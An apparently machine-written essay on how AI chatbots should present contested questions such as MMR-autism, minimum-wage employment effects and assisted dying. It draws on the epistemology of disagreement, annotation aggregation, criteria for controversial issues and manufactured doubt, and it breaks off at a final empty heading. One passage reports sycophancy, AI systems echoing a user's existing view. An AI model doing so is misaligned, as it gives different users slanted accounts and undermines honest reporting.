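# How AI systems should present expert and moral disagreement

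## What an AI has to decide when it answers a contested question

A contested question is one to which informed people, or large groups of people, give incompatible answers. Users ask AI chatbots such questions about medicine, economics, law and morals. In each reply, the chatbot reports the disagreement, sides with one answer or doesn't mention the disagreement. Developers influence which of these it does through the data they collect, the way they train the system and the written rules they give it. How an AI should present disagreement is a problem in AI ethics and AI governance. Work on this problem draws on the older field of the epistemology of disagreement, in which philosophers ask what a person should believe on learning that other well-informed people disagree.

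### Three example questions

People argue in public about whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, whether moderate rises in the minimum wage reduce employment, and whether assisted dying should be legal, but the reasons for the disagreement differ from question to question.

Scientists have settled the question of whether vaccines cause autism. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that found no increase in autism diagnoses after MMR vaccination before the age of two. The researchers used health records from 2015 to 2024 and followed each child to the age of eight or their last doctor's appointment, according to Technology Networks. CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* reports that a World Health Organization committee's review of 31 studies, published in December 2025, found no causal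 link. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), however, rewrote its web page in November 2025 to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, Scientific American reported. The fact-check *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* notes that the change came under a health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines.

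Economists disagree even about what the existing studies of minimum wages show. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) collects estimates of the percentage change in employment for each one percent that a minimum wage adds to pay. The median across 72 published studies was −0.13, so job losses cancel about 13 percent of the possible earnings gain. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) surveys the US research and finds that most of it shows a fall in employment, especially among younger and less-educated workers, according to UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026). Both summaries can be accurate, since most estimates can be negative while the median is small.

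The dispute goes beyond emphasis, though. *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) uses nearly the same data to rerun a prominent study that found no job losses across 138 minimum-wage increases. The original study divided employment by current population, which can hide job losses when a state also loses people: 600 jobs among 1,000 people and 588 jobs among 980 people both give 0.6. Holding population constant, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found significant job losses. Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* compares restaurants in states that raised their minimum wage with those in states that kept the federal one. Pay grew about 7.7 percent more in the states that raised it, while employment differed by 0.3 percent, give or take 3.3. That range is consistent with no job loss, but also with a loss about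 three times the median in Dube and Zipperer.

In an older poll of leading US economists by the Kent A. Clark Center, 34 percent agreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 32 percent disagreed and 24 percent were uncertain. The example says "moderate" because the size of the rise matters. When pollsters asked about $15, 45 percent agreed that employment would fall in many states and 14 percent disagreed, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy group.

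People can disagree about assisted dying even when they agree on most of the facts. In September 2026 the British House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill to allow it for terminally ill adults in England and Wales, a year after passing an almost identical bill by 23 votes (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026). Opponents feared that vulnerable people would come under pressure. Zubir Ahmed, a lawmaker and cancer surgeon, said that his own forecasts of whether a patient had six months to live were wrong as often as right. Better data on prognosis could address Ahmed's concern, but it could not settle whether the bill was "wrong in principle", as the Catholic archbishop Richard Moth called it, or how to weigh a dying person's wishes against the risk to somebody else.

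### The choices inside an answer

An AI that answers a contested question makes four separate choices: which views to mention, how much space to give each, whether to say which is right, and how certain to sound. If a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism and the AI replies "No", it has mentioned only one view, said that view is right, and sounded certain. It could instead give the same answer with the same certainty, add a sentence on what the CDC wrote in November 2025, and explain why the WHO's experts conclude otherwise. Giving each side half the reply would be much harder to defend, because it would create false balance, which means presenting views as equally well supported when they are not.

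If a user asks whether minimum wages reduce employment, a simple "yes" or "no" matches the view of only one group of economists. It creates a false consensus, the impression that a question is settled when informed people still disagree. The AI can still take a position, for example by saying that most estimates show small job losses, that researchers dispute whether the near-zero results are reliable, and that its own confidence is moderate.

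On assisted dying, an AI can be 90 percent sure that doctors predict the time of death poorly. It is less clear what being 90 percent sure that the law should change would mean. The AI would have to weigh mercy, choice and protection against one another, and philosophers dispute whether a user who weighs them differently is mistaken. Declining to discuss the matter is also a choice, since it leaves users with whatever they had heard before.

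### Why disagreement is information

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, use a distinction from epistemology to explain what a user loses when an AI leaves a disagreement out. First-order evidence bears on the question itself, such as the health records of vaccinated children or job counts in states that raised the minimum wage. Higher-order evidence bears on how reliable one's evidence or reasoning is. The standard example is the discovery that someone equally well informed has reached a different conclusion. This discovery adds no data about jobs, but it is often a reason to be less confident in one's interpretation of the data.

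To a user who has heard only about the study that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reran, its result may seem firm, because it estimated an effect on employment of almost exactly zero, with a small margin of error. On learning that the two economists changed the denominator and found job losses, the user should become less confident in that result, even before forming an opinion about denominators. The margin of error did not include this uncertainty, because it covers chance variation in the data but not the choices that analysts make.

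Higher-order evidence can also raise confidence. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 studies of vaccines and autism, conducted by independent researchers in seven countries and covering over 5.6 million people, according to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). Agreement among people who used different data and methods is stronger support than agreement among people who used the same ones. An AI that writes "research shows no link to autism" and "research shows no job losses" in the same flat tone gives the user no reason to trust the vaccine answer more.

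Fazelpour and Fleisher call disagreement "epistemically meaningful" when it is itself evidence about the question, or about how far to trust an answer to it. Much of their argument concerns the stages before an AI answers. They introduce the term *perspectival homogenization* for cases where some step in designing, evaluating or aligning an AI system unjustifiably excludes relevant disagreement or weakens its influence. A majority vote can exclude a minority view completely, while a weighted average may only weaken it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the harm is ethical as well as epistemic. They cite models that disproportionately mislabel posts in African American English as toxic, which is also unfair to the people who wrote them. They want developers to check for homogenization at every step, partly because the team that labels the data often cannot see how its decisions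 affect the finished model.

Behind this stand four reasons for thinking that disagreement helps people to know things:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and methods to a task, so their errors coincide less often. Members of a mixed group also expect to differ, and share more of what they know.
- Standpoint epistemology, a branch of feminist philosophy, holds that people who have reflected together on an oppression and resisted it can gain concepts and habits of attention that others lack. Belonging to the group is not enough, which is why Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against recruiting by demographic category alone.
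- Argument draws out reasons. Someone who denies a claim owes a justification and expects one back, and each side looks hard for flaws in the other's case. Groups that disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.
- Disagreement is higher-order evidence, in the way that the minimum-wage example illustrates.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can be informative even when a question has a factual answer. They reject the common assumption in AI research that disagreement matters only for subjective tasks and is otherwise error that averaging removes. Medical experts, for example, disagree in informative ways when they label clinical data. An evaluator who happens to know of other datasets may be the only one to see that a model's output endangers someone's privacy, and a majority vote would treat that evaluator as an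 outlier. Their claim also applies well to the minimum wage. Its effect on the number of jobs is a factual question, and disagreement among economists is still evidence of how well anyone knows the answer.

Their case is strongest for the teams that build AI systems, because most of the benefits they list arise among people who work on a task together and can question one another. Someone reading a chatbot's reply is not in that position. The point about higher-order evidence does apply to the reader, and their discussion of AI output relies on it. They say less about how to display a disagreement. They suggest balanced space for equally justified views and proportionate space where a consensus is justified, and they call the wider question "normatively complex". Their definition also protects only *relevant* disagreement, and it cannot settle on its own whether the CDC's departure from the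 consensus on vaccines is relevant.

### How training removes disagreement

Disagreement can disappear before a user types anything. Developers pay annotators to label examples and commonly keep the majority label. If six of ten annotators judge a post harmless and four judge it hateful, the dataset records "harmless", as it would if all ten had agreed. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's candidate replies, developers fit a reward model that turns those judgements into a single score, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that score highly.

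In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what can be lost when people's judgements of AI replies are aggregated. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so a rule that rewards one answer suppresses the other. For the study, they took topics from Malaysian online discussion and wrote prompts on matters such as religion, language and labour. Each prompt had three AI replies, judged by three of the 20 participants, who could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three judges. On those prompts, a rule that keeps only the most accepted reply discards at least one other that a majority accepted.

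The 79 percent figure does not show by itself that the discarded replies represent distinct cultural outlooks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they were shown, about 65 percent, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, roughly 80 percent of the prompts would have shown the same pattern. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence. On the use of Malay in a private company, for instance, all three judges accepted a piece of pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a reply about the tension between national language and office norms because it explained that tension. The study does establish that people often find several answers acceptable and that a single-winner rule cannot record this. It is unclear how much of this loss reaches a finished chatbot, because Chua and colleagues trained no reward model, and a model that scores every reply could still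 give a close runner-up a high score.

### Reliability, autonomy and expertise

A developer who preserved every disagreement would still have to decide what to show. One aim is reliability, which means leaving the user with true beliefs, held about as firmly as the evidence warrants. That depends on the answer's effect on the reader as well as the truth of each sentence. A parent could read a long account of the CDC's web page in which every statement is true and still come away thinking that scientists are evenly split.

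An AI also has to consider epistemic autonomy, a person's ability and right to form beliefs by their own judgement. It respects this by giving users reasons and rival views to examine. On vaccines, this can conflict with reliability. Suppose a developer finds that any mention of the CDC's page makes some parents doubt a true answer. Reliability is then a reason to leave the page out. But a parent may want to know who disagrees and why, in order to judge for themselves, and an AI that leaves the page out prevents this without telling them.

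Deference to expertise means passing on what the people best placed to judge have concluded. Few users can check an econometric study, so expert opinion is the best guide most of them have. Deference conflicts with reliability if an AI can judge the evidence better than the experts. An AI that had found a real flaw in one camp's minimum-wage studies would be more reliable if it told the user which side was right, but to defer it would have to report that economists remain divided. Expertise is also limited in scope. Psychiatrists can speak with authority on how to safeguard people with mental illness under an assisted-dying law, but they have no comparable authority on how much a dying person's choice should count.

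### How an AI differs from a journalist or a teacher

Journalists and teachers face the same choices, but each is one source among many, while a single AI model answers questions from very many people. If it gives a slanted summary of the minimum-wage research, it can repeat that slant across many conversations. Users who compare notes may then take their agreement as confirmation, even though they all got the summary from the same model.

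A newspaper article is the same for all its readers, so a critic can point to a misleading sentence. An AI writes a new reply for each user, so it can explain what an elasticity is to a student and skip the explanation for an economist. It can also give two people different accounts of who disagrees without either of them knowing. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to echo the view a user already holds, makes this more likely.

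Users can also ask an AI as many follow-up questions as they like, which they can rarely do with a journalist or a teacher. The first reply can therefore be short and leave the details of a dispute for later. This works only if the user knows that the dispute exists. Someone who reads that minimum-wage increases don't reduce employment, with no sign that economists disagree about this, has little reason to ask more.

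## Deciding whether a question is still open

Before answering a question, an AI has to decide whether to present it as disputed. Teachers face the same decision, and philosophers of education have argued about it for decades. They call teaching *directive* when the teacher means to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and *non-directive* when the teacher wants students to understand the claim without persuading them either way. An AI that tells a parent "No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism" is doing something close to directive teaching.

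### Three criteria from the classroom

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if people disagree about it. A teacher can check this with an opinion poll. But somebody disagrees about almost everything. A small number of people deny that the Holocaust happened, and a teacher who applied the criterion strictly would have to present whether it happened as an open question.

Under the epistemic criterion, as Warnick and Smith summarise it, a question is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. The number of people on each side does not matter. The criterion goes back to the philosopher Robert Dearden (1981), and Michael Hand wrote its best-known defence in 2008. Tillson (2017) explains in *When to teach for belief* that, under this criterion, teachers should teach what is known to be true as true, correct what is known to be false,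 and teach other serious possibilities non-directively.

Under the political criterion, a question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, do not settle it. A teacher who applies this criterion can teach that slavery is wrong and stay neutral about tax rates. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy propose a related "politically authentic" criterion, under which a question is open while it is being contested in legislatures, courts and elections.

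The three criteria give different verdicts on the example questions:

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Open | Settled: no | No verdict, since public values have no bearing on it |
| Do moderate rises in the minimum wage reduce employment? | Open | Open | No verdict, for the same reason |
| Should assisted dying be legal? | Open | Open, unless one side has a decisive argument | Open |

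On vaccines, the behavioural criterion gives the wrong answer because it counts doubters whatever their reasons. The politically authentic criterion may do no better. The CDC and the US health secretary have made the question a live political one, and it would be odd if a government could reopen a scientific question by rewriting a web page. The philosopher Emily Robertson separates disputes between experts and the public from disputes among experts, according to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. Both kinds can be heated, so an AI that judged only by how much people argue could not tell the vaccine question from the minimum-wage one.

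The epistemic criterion leaves the minimum wage question open but rules out some answers. For example, no economist could reasonably hold that a minimum wage would never eliminate jobs, however high it was set.

The epistemic and political criteria can give different answers about how to teach assisted dying. Suppose a philosopher found a conclusive argument that dying people have a right to help in ending their lives. Under the epistemic criterion, a teacher who understood the argument should teach its conclusion, even if Parliament were closely divided. Under the political criterion, the teacher should stay neutral as long as citizens who accept equal rights can disagree. Public reason liberals, who want state institutions to rely only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, would restrict the epistemic criterion in this way. Tillson (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims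 and Content of Public Schooling* that the considerations behind their view support the unrestricted criterion, and that the restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them.

### Objections to Hand's criterion

Hand argues from the view that education aims at rational thought and action. If teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, he writes, they imply that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". He therefore thinks teachers should endorse what the evidence settles. They should not endorse what it leaves unsettled, because in his view they could then produce belief only by non-rational means, which is indoctrination.

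Warnick and Smith deny that neutrality teaches students to ignore evidence. When a maths teacher sets a problem and withholds the answer, students don't conclude that there is no answer, because they understand that they are supposed to work it out. Tillson accepts this point, though he thinks a teacher who leaves a student's unreasonable belief unchallenged is neglecting a duty. Warnick and Smith's argument is weaker for a chatbot, because most users ask it for an answer, not an exercise, and may take its neutrality to mean that nobody knows.

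Tillson's own objection is to the claim about indoctrination. Evidence can be good enough to make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, and a teacher can pass on that evidence honestly. By the same reasoning, an AI that explains why it thinks small job losses are more likely than none is not indoctrinating anyone. So an AI need not withhold its view just because a question is open.

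Warnick and Smith also propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers state the position they find most reasonable, give their reasons and invite students to consider why they might be wrong. Hand replies that there can be no third category, since a teacher either intends to impart a belief or does not. He adds that he never opposed teachers disclosing their own views. The reply is logically correct, but it makes the distinction hard to use. As Tillson points out, two teachers could behave identically while only one of them was teaching directively. This problem is worse with an AI, because its intentions are unclear and users see only its words. A developer would have to apply the criterion to what the AI asserts, what it hedges and which of the user's claims it corrects.

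In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections made since 2008 and defends the criterion again. Tillson defends a narrower version, limited to "momentous" propositions, where a person who isn't correctly informed is likely to suffer for it. Tillson argues that people who know the truth about such propositions have a duty to volunteer it, and gives the example of a doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer but never tells a heavy smoker because the patient didn't ask. Tillson also suggests that teachers should wait for expert consensus before they teach a claim as true, because most of their authority comes from experts. Some of Darwin's early supporters may have known that he was right while biologists were still divided, but a schoolteacher would have struggled to tell that they knew.

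### Dissent that harms inquiry

Judging whether contrary views go against reason is harder when someone has a stake in making a settled question look open. Tobacco companies paid for research that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer, and the appearance of a scientific dispute lasted for decades. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, try to specify when dissent impedes the growth of knowledge.

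They do not make bad motives the test. Their example is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can usefully spread them over more lines of research. Some climate sceptics are sincere, and it is very difficult to prove that a scientist is insincere.

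Biddle and Leuschner start instead from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug has no serious side effects takes more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Every study trades one kind of error against another, so a trade-off is not a bias in itself. Dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental, they propose, if all four of these conditions hold:

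1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe practical consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates the established standards of its field.
3. The research protects industry from error at the public's expense.
4. Industry and the public are largely different people, so that one side gains from the trade-off and the other bears the risk.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical similar to human oestrogen, shows how the conditions apply together. Ninety percent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, while no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. That choice made them less likely to raise a false alarm but much more likely to miss a danger, and it broke the toxicology rule that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

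The harm to knowledge comes from what people do with the research. After two critics attacked the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures with a flawed statistical argument, a US congressman sent the scientists who produced the graph long demands for data, computer code and funding records. One of them, Michael Mann, described replying as a major drain on his time. Biddle and Leuschner contrast this with poor research that denies Einstein's view of simultaneity, which physicists could ignore because no powerful group would gain from spreading it. They therefore claim only that dissent meeting their conditions is likely to do harm as societies are now organised. Dissent that fails one of the conditions may still be harmful.

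### Why it is hard to identify harmful dissent

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), reject all the usual criteria for inappropriate dissent as flawed and argue that the usual ways of fighting such dissent could make matters worse. They think a useful criterion must reliably pick out bad dissent and leave legitimate dissent alone. A rule against financial interests fails this test. Furman recounts in a review of the book that the vaccine advocate Paul Offit has investments in the vaccine industry and a former chair of the IPCC has investments in alternative energy, so the rule would exclude both.

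*When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller, 2021) presents objections to Biddle and Leuschner's account. Whether a study violated a standard is often itself in dispute, as when one group treats a pattern in the data as signal and another treats it as noise. The conditions about industry also miss clear cases, such as denial of the safety of childhood vaccines, which works against the interests of the companies that make them. Missing such cases does not refute an account that offers only sufficient conditions, but an AI using those conditions would get no help with the MMR question.

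Miller tries to repair the account by calling dissent inappropriate if it came about through a politically illegitimate process, if it would distribute risks unjustly, or if its standards of evidence are unworkable. Standards are unworkable when they can't separate a real effect from chance, or when somebody has set them to rule out an unwelcome result. For example, in one experiment, nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn died after eight days. In the next one, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and called the corn safe. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* drops the emphasis on motives and stakes and names skewed science and effective public dissemination as the core factors. These would cover vaccine dissent better than the conditions about industry do. Neither repair gives an AI a mechanical test, since people will also dispute what is unjust or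 skewed.

Reliability matters more for a system that has to classify thousands of disputes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dissenting views are harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful views and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest will flag 90 harmful views and 90 legitimate ones, so half of its flags will be mistakes.

But the objection is strongest against using a criterion to exclude dissent. An AI has to present the vaccine question somehow, and if it refuses to classify the question, the choice is left to habit or accident. It can use the conditions to decide what to investigate. If a study used a rat strain insensitive to the substance being tested, the AI can say so, and the user can see why the study deserves little weight. The AI can do this without labeling the dissent as harmful or guessing at anyone's motives. This also fits the remedy that Intemann and de Melo-Martin (2018)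 themselves propose in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, which is to build justified trust in mainstream science instead of targeting dissenters.

### A test case: whether COVID-19 is airborne

The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads shows how the criteria would have worked when the accepted view was wrong. On 28 March 2020, the WHO announced in *FACT CHECK* that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" and that the droplets carrying it were too heavy to hang in the air. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) report in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that the WHO called the opposite claim "misinformation", although many scientists thought airborne spread likely. The aerosol scientist Lidia Morawska contacted dozens of colleagues in March. They emailed the WHO on 1 April and met its officials by video two days later, according to Medical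 Brief.

The WHO changed its position on airborne spread slowly, as the dated statements in *Changing views of how COVID spreads* show. In July 2020 it wrote that short-range aerosol transmission in crowded indoor spaces "cannot be ruled out", and in October that it could occur in such places. In April 2021 it added that aerosols can stay suspended in the air, and in December 2021 it first used the word "airborne". An AI that treated the WHO's position as settled would have been wrong at first and then late with each change. Human fact-checkers had the same difficulty. The Philippine fact-checking group VERA Files corrected a claim about what the WHO had said by citing its July view that airborne spread "has not been demonstrated". The correction described the WHO's view accurately but would not have helped a reader who wanted to know how the virus spreads.

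In early April 2020, the criteria would have led an AI to different answers:

- **Behavioural:** The AI would have reported a disagreement, which was right. By the same rule it would also have presented the rumour that 5G masts spread the virus as an open question.
- **Epistemic:** The result depends on how the AI judged what was reasonable. If it took official statements as decisive, it would have written "not airborne". If it had looked at the arguments, it would have found that nobody had ruled out airborne spread and that qualified people had reasons to suspect it.
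- **Political:** Public values do not determine how a virus travels, so the AI would have had no guidance.
- **Biddle and Leuschner's conditions:** The AI would not have classed the aerosol scientists' dissent as detrimental. They wanted more protection for the public, at the cost of more spending on masks and ventilation, so the condition about favouring industry fails.

Miller offers a further test, which applies to the consensus instead of the dissent. He argues that a consensus probably rests on knowledge if its members share background assumptions, mean the same things by their terms, draw on evidence from varied methods, and are socially diverse. The consensus against airborne spread did badly on the condition about evidence. Jimenez and colleagues trace it to the public health official Charles Chapin, who in 1910 judged airborne transmission very unlikely. Researchers who did not understand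 aerosols then misread their evidence to fit that view, until a 1962 study showed that tuberculosis spreads through the air. Morawska co-wrote this history, so it is partly an account by the side that won, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) supports part of it. It found that the initial British infection-control guidance was flawed because it failed to consider the extent of aerosol spread, and it recommended a broader membership for the body that writes such guidance.

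An objection from qualified scientists isn't enough reason for an AI to treat a question as open. Peter Duesberg, a qualified molecular biologist, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Miller argues that the consensus on HIV passes the tests of varied evidence and social diversity, and that personal investment in a theory best explains Duesberg's dissent. The useful difference between the two cases is what supported the accepted view. An AI could have looked for that support in April 2020 without knowing how the argument over airborne transmission would end. It might then have written that the WHO considered the virus not airborne, that some aerosol scientists disagreed, that the evidence didn't yet exclude either view, and that opening a window was an easy precaution.

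### A four-way sorting

None of the three classroom criteria is enough alone, but the epistemic criterion does best on the factual examples. An AI, or a developer preparing guidance for one, can combine it with the checks on consensus and dissent in a short procedure:

1. Split the question into separate claims, and mark each as a claim about facts or about values.
2. For each factual claim, check whether the accepted answer rests on several kinds of evidence, whether researchers in all the relevant fields share it, and whether any dissenter has raised a point that nobody has answered. (Identifying the relevant experts is a problem of its own.)
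3. For each claim about values, ask whether reasonable people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree.
4. Classify the question as *settled*, *open on the evidence*, *open on values* or *mixed*.
5. Record the date, and what new evidence or argument would change the classification.

"Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" is settled. "Do moderate rises in the minimum wage reduce employment?" is open on the evidence. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" is mixed, because it also depends on how much a pay rise for many workers matters compared with a lost job for a few. Assisted dying is also mixed. How well doctors predict death is a factual question, but whether helping someone to die is wrong in principle is open on values. Some questions about values are settled, such as whether slavery is wrong.

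Treating a settled question as open creates false balance, which can lead people to act on the worse answer. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa distrusted mainstream scientists and consulted those who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Furman puts the resulting avoidable deaths at 330,000. Presenting a consensus that doesn't exist can stop people from taking precautions or looking for better answers. Jimenez and colleagues argue that earlier acceptance of airborne spread of COVID-19 would have led to earlier advice on masks and ventilation and less money wasted on disinfecting surfaces. Dale Fisher, who chaired the steering committee of a WHO outbreak network, doubts that the confusion had a defining effect on the pandemic. Overconfidence also reduces trust. Sandman (2022), writing about the WHO's announcement, warns that people who rely on a confident statement may feel betrayed when it turns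 out to be wrong.

Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles suggests how to weigh these mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the accepted answer is right, *B* the harm of presenting it as open if it is right, and *C* the harm of presenting it as settled if it is wrong. Calling it settled does less expected harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a false consensus would do nine times as much harm as false balance, the AI should be more than 90 percent sure of the answer before calling it settled. In April 2020 the threshold for "not airborne" was high, because false assurance could expose people to infection, while opening a window needlessly would do little harm. On vaccines, false balance can put children at risk of measles, and the evidence is strong enough to pass even a high threshold.

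The stakes should affect whether an AI calls a question open, but not the probability it states. An AI that exaggerated its confidence in vaccines because the subject is important would mislead its users. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave others to decide what to accept. Biddle and Leuschner think this objection fails. An AI can partly follow Jeffrey's advice by saying how confident it is, but it still has to decide whether to mention a dissenting view.

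### When people dispute the sorting

People also disagree about whether a question is settled. The CDC's revised page, for example, states that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. If any such objection were enough to reopen a question, we would in effect be using the behavioural criterion again, because anyone could reopen a question by denying that it was settled.

The AI should instead examine the reason behind the objection. No study can exclude every possible effect of a vaccine in every child, so a standard that demands this is unworkable in Miller's sense and would leave every claim of "no effect" permanently unsettled. The aerosol scientists' objection to the WHO, by contrast, pointed to a route of infection that researchers could investigate, and new evidence could have shown the objection to be wrong.

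When the objection is a good one and the AI can't resolve it, the AI can choose the classification it finds best supported and tell the user that others would classify the question differently, and why. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* similarly recommends that expert committees publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court judges publish dissenting opinions. On the minimum wage, an AI could write that it treats the effect on jobs as an open question, that some economists consider the evidence of job losses strong enough to settle it, and that the disagreement is partly about whether to divide employment by current population.

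## Weighing dissenters by expertise and independence

Once an AI has classified a question as open, it has to decide whose disagreement to report and how seriously the reader should take it. In the minimum-wage debate, for example, that decision should depend on how many economists are on each side, how good each of them is at judging the question, and whether they reached their views separately.

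### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. The layperson, or "novice", has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them for judging the experts. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses has a similar problem, but can at least find out whether each was at the scene and has good eyesight. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as necessarily blind. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes do better, and lists five kinds of evidence they might use:

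1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' appraisals of the two, including degrees and other credentials
4. signs of interests or biases
5. the experts' track records

An AI is only partly a novice. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense knows many truths about a field's main questions and can work out answers to new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. An AI that has read the minimum-wage literature can be an expert in the weak sense without knowing whether minimum wages cause job losses. Weak expertise is enough to report the dispute accurately, but settling it takes strong expertise, which AI systems now have in some fields.

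Arguments are the evidence an AI can use best. Goldman's novices struggle with them because many premises are *esoteric*, meaning only specialists can tell whether they are true. A novice can still judge a debate indirectly. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce those without knowing more. An AI can check some esoteric premises directly. With the data from the disputed minimum-wage study, it could run the analysis with and without dividing employment by current population and see how much the result changes.

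Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them check that candidates share the methods and beliefs the awarders consider fundamental. A whole profession can therefore have impressive credentials and doubtful expertise, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued about mental health professionals. An AI can easily look up credentials, but they will not help it choose between the two sides of the minimum wage debate, since both include well-qualified economists.

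Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of the company-sponsored ones. The gap may be partly due to companies choosing to fund studies of drugs that looked promising, so it doesn't show that any particular study was biased. An AI can read the funding statements of hundreds of papers and report such a pattern, but it will have more trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares. If researchers who compete for money all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, an AI that learned the subject from their papers has little to check those papers against.

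Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. Novices can then place some trust in the people whom a proven expert trains or recommends. An AI could compare thousands of old forecasts with what happened, which no juror has time to do. But economists disagree even about what happened after past minimum wage increases, so the AI has no agreed results to score their forecasts against. Many contested questions have this problem, because a dispute that events could easily settle would probably have ended.

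### What disagreement between peers calls for

Suppose two economists are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. They have read the same studies, but one is 80 percent confident that a minimum-wage increase will cause job losses, and the other is 20 percent confident. Philosophers disagree about how each should respond to the other's view.

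According to *conciliatory* views, both should become less confident. Adam Elga defends a strong version, the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own. Here, both economists would end up close to 50 percent. Elga argues that the alternative leads to absurdity. If the first economist assumed in each disagreement that her peer had made the mistake, she could eventually conclude from these supposed mistakes that she was the better economist, without ever having checked who was right. David Christensen, another conciliationist, holds that she should set aside the disputed reasoning when she judges how reliable her critic is. Otherwise she could dismiss any critic by arguing that she is right, so the critic must be wrong.

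*Steadfast* views allow someone who has judged the evidence correctly to keep their opinion. Kelly (2006) argues that the original evidence still counts after the disagreement is discovered. If the studies really do support job losses, the economist who saw this has better grounds than the one who misread them, and splitting the difference would ignore that. Conciliationists can answer that the economist who misread the studies feels just as sure. But their own view seems to require suspending judgement on almost everything that intelligent people dispute. Elga responds that in large moral and political disputes, people usually disagree about so many connected questions that they don't consider each other peers.

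This debate matters less for most readers of an AI's answer, because they have not studied the evidence themselves. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, points out that virtually everyone on both sides accepts that other people's opinions are evidence for someone who has nothing else to go on. For such a reader, disagreement among qualified economists is a large part of the available evidence. A reader who can follow the econometrics also needs to know what the economists disagree about. On Kelly's view, that reader may be right to side with the better argument, but they cannot assess the arguments if the answer says only that economists are divided.

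The two views do differ on how confident the AI itself should be. Suppose an AI has worked through the studies and is 80 percent confident of job losses. A developer who accepts the equal weight view would want it to report a lower figure if many equally reliable economists disagree. A developer who agrees with Kelly would let it report 80 percent if it had assessed the studies correctly.

A count of opinions also leaves out how confident people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "disagreement" can cover any difference in confidence. In this sense, two economists disagree if one is 55 percent sure of job losses and the other is 95 percent sure, though both would answer "yes" in a poll.

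### How much each extra opinion adds

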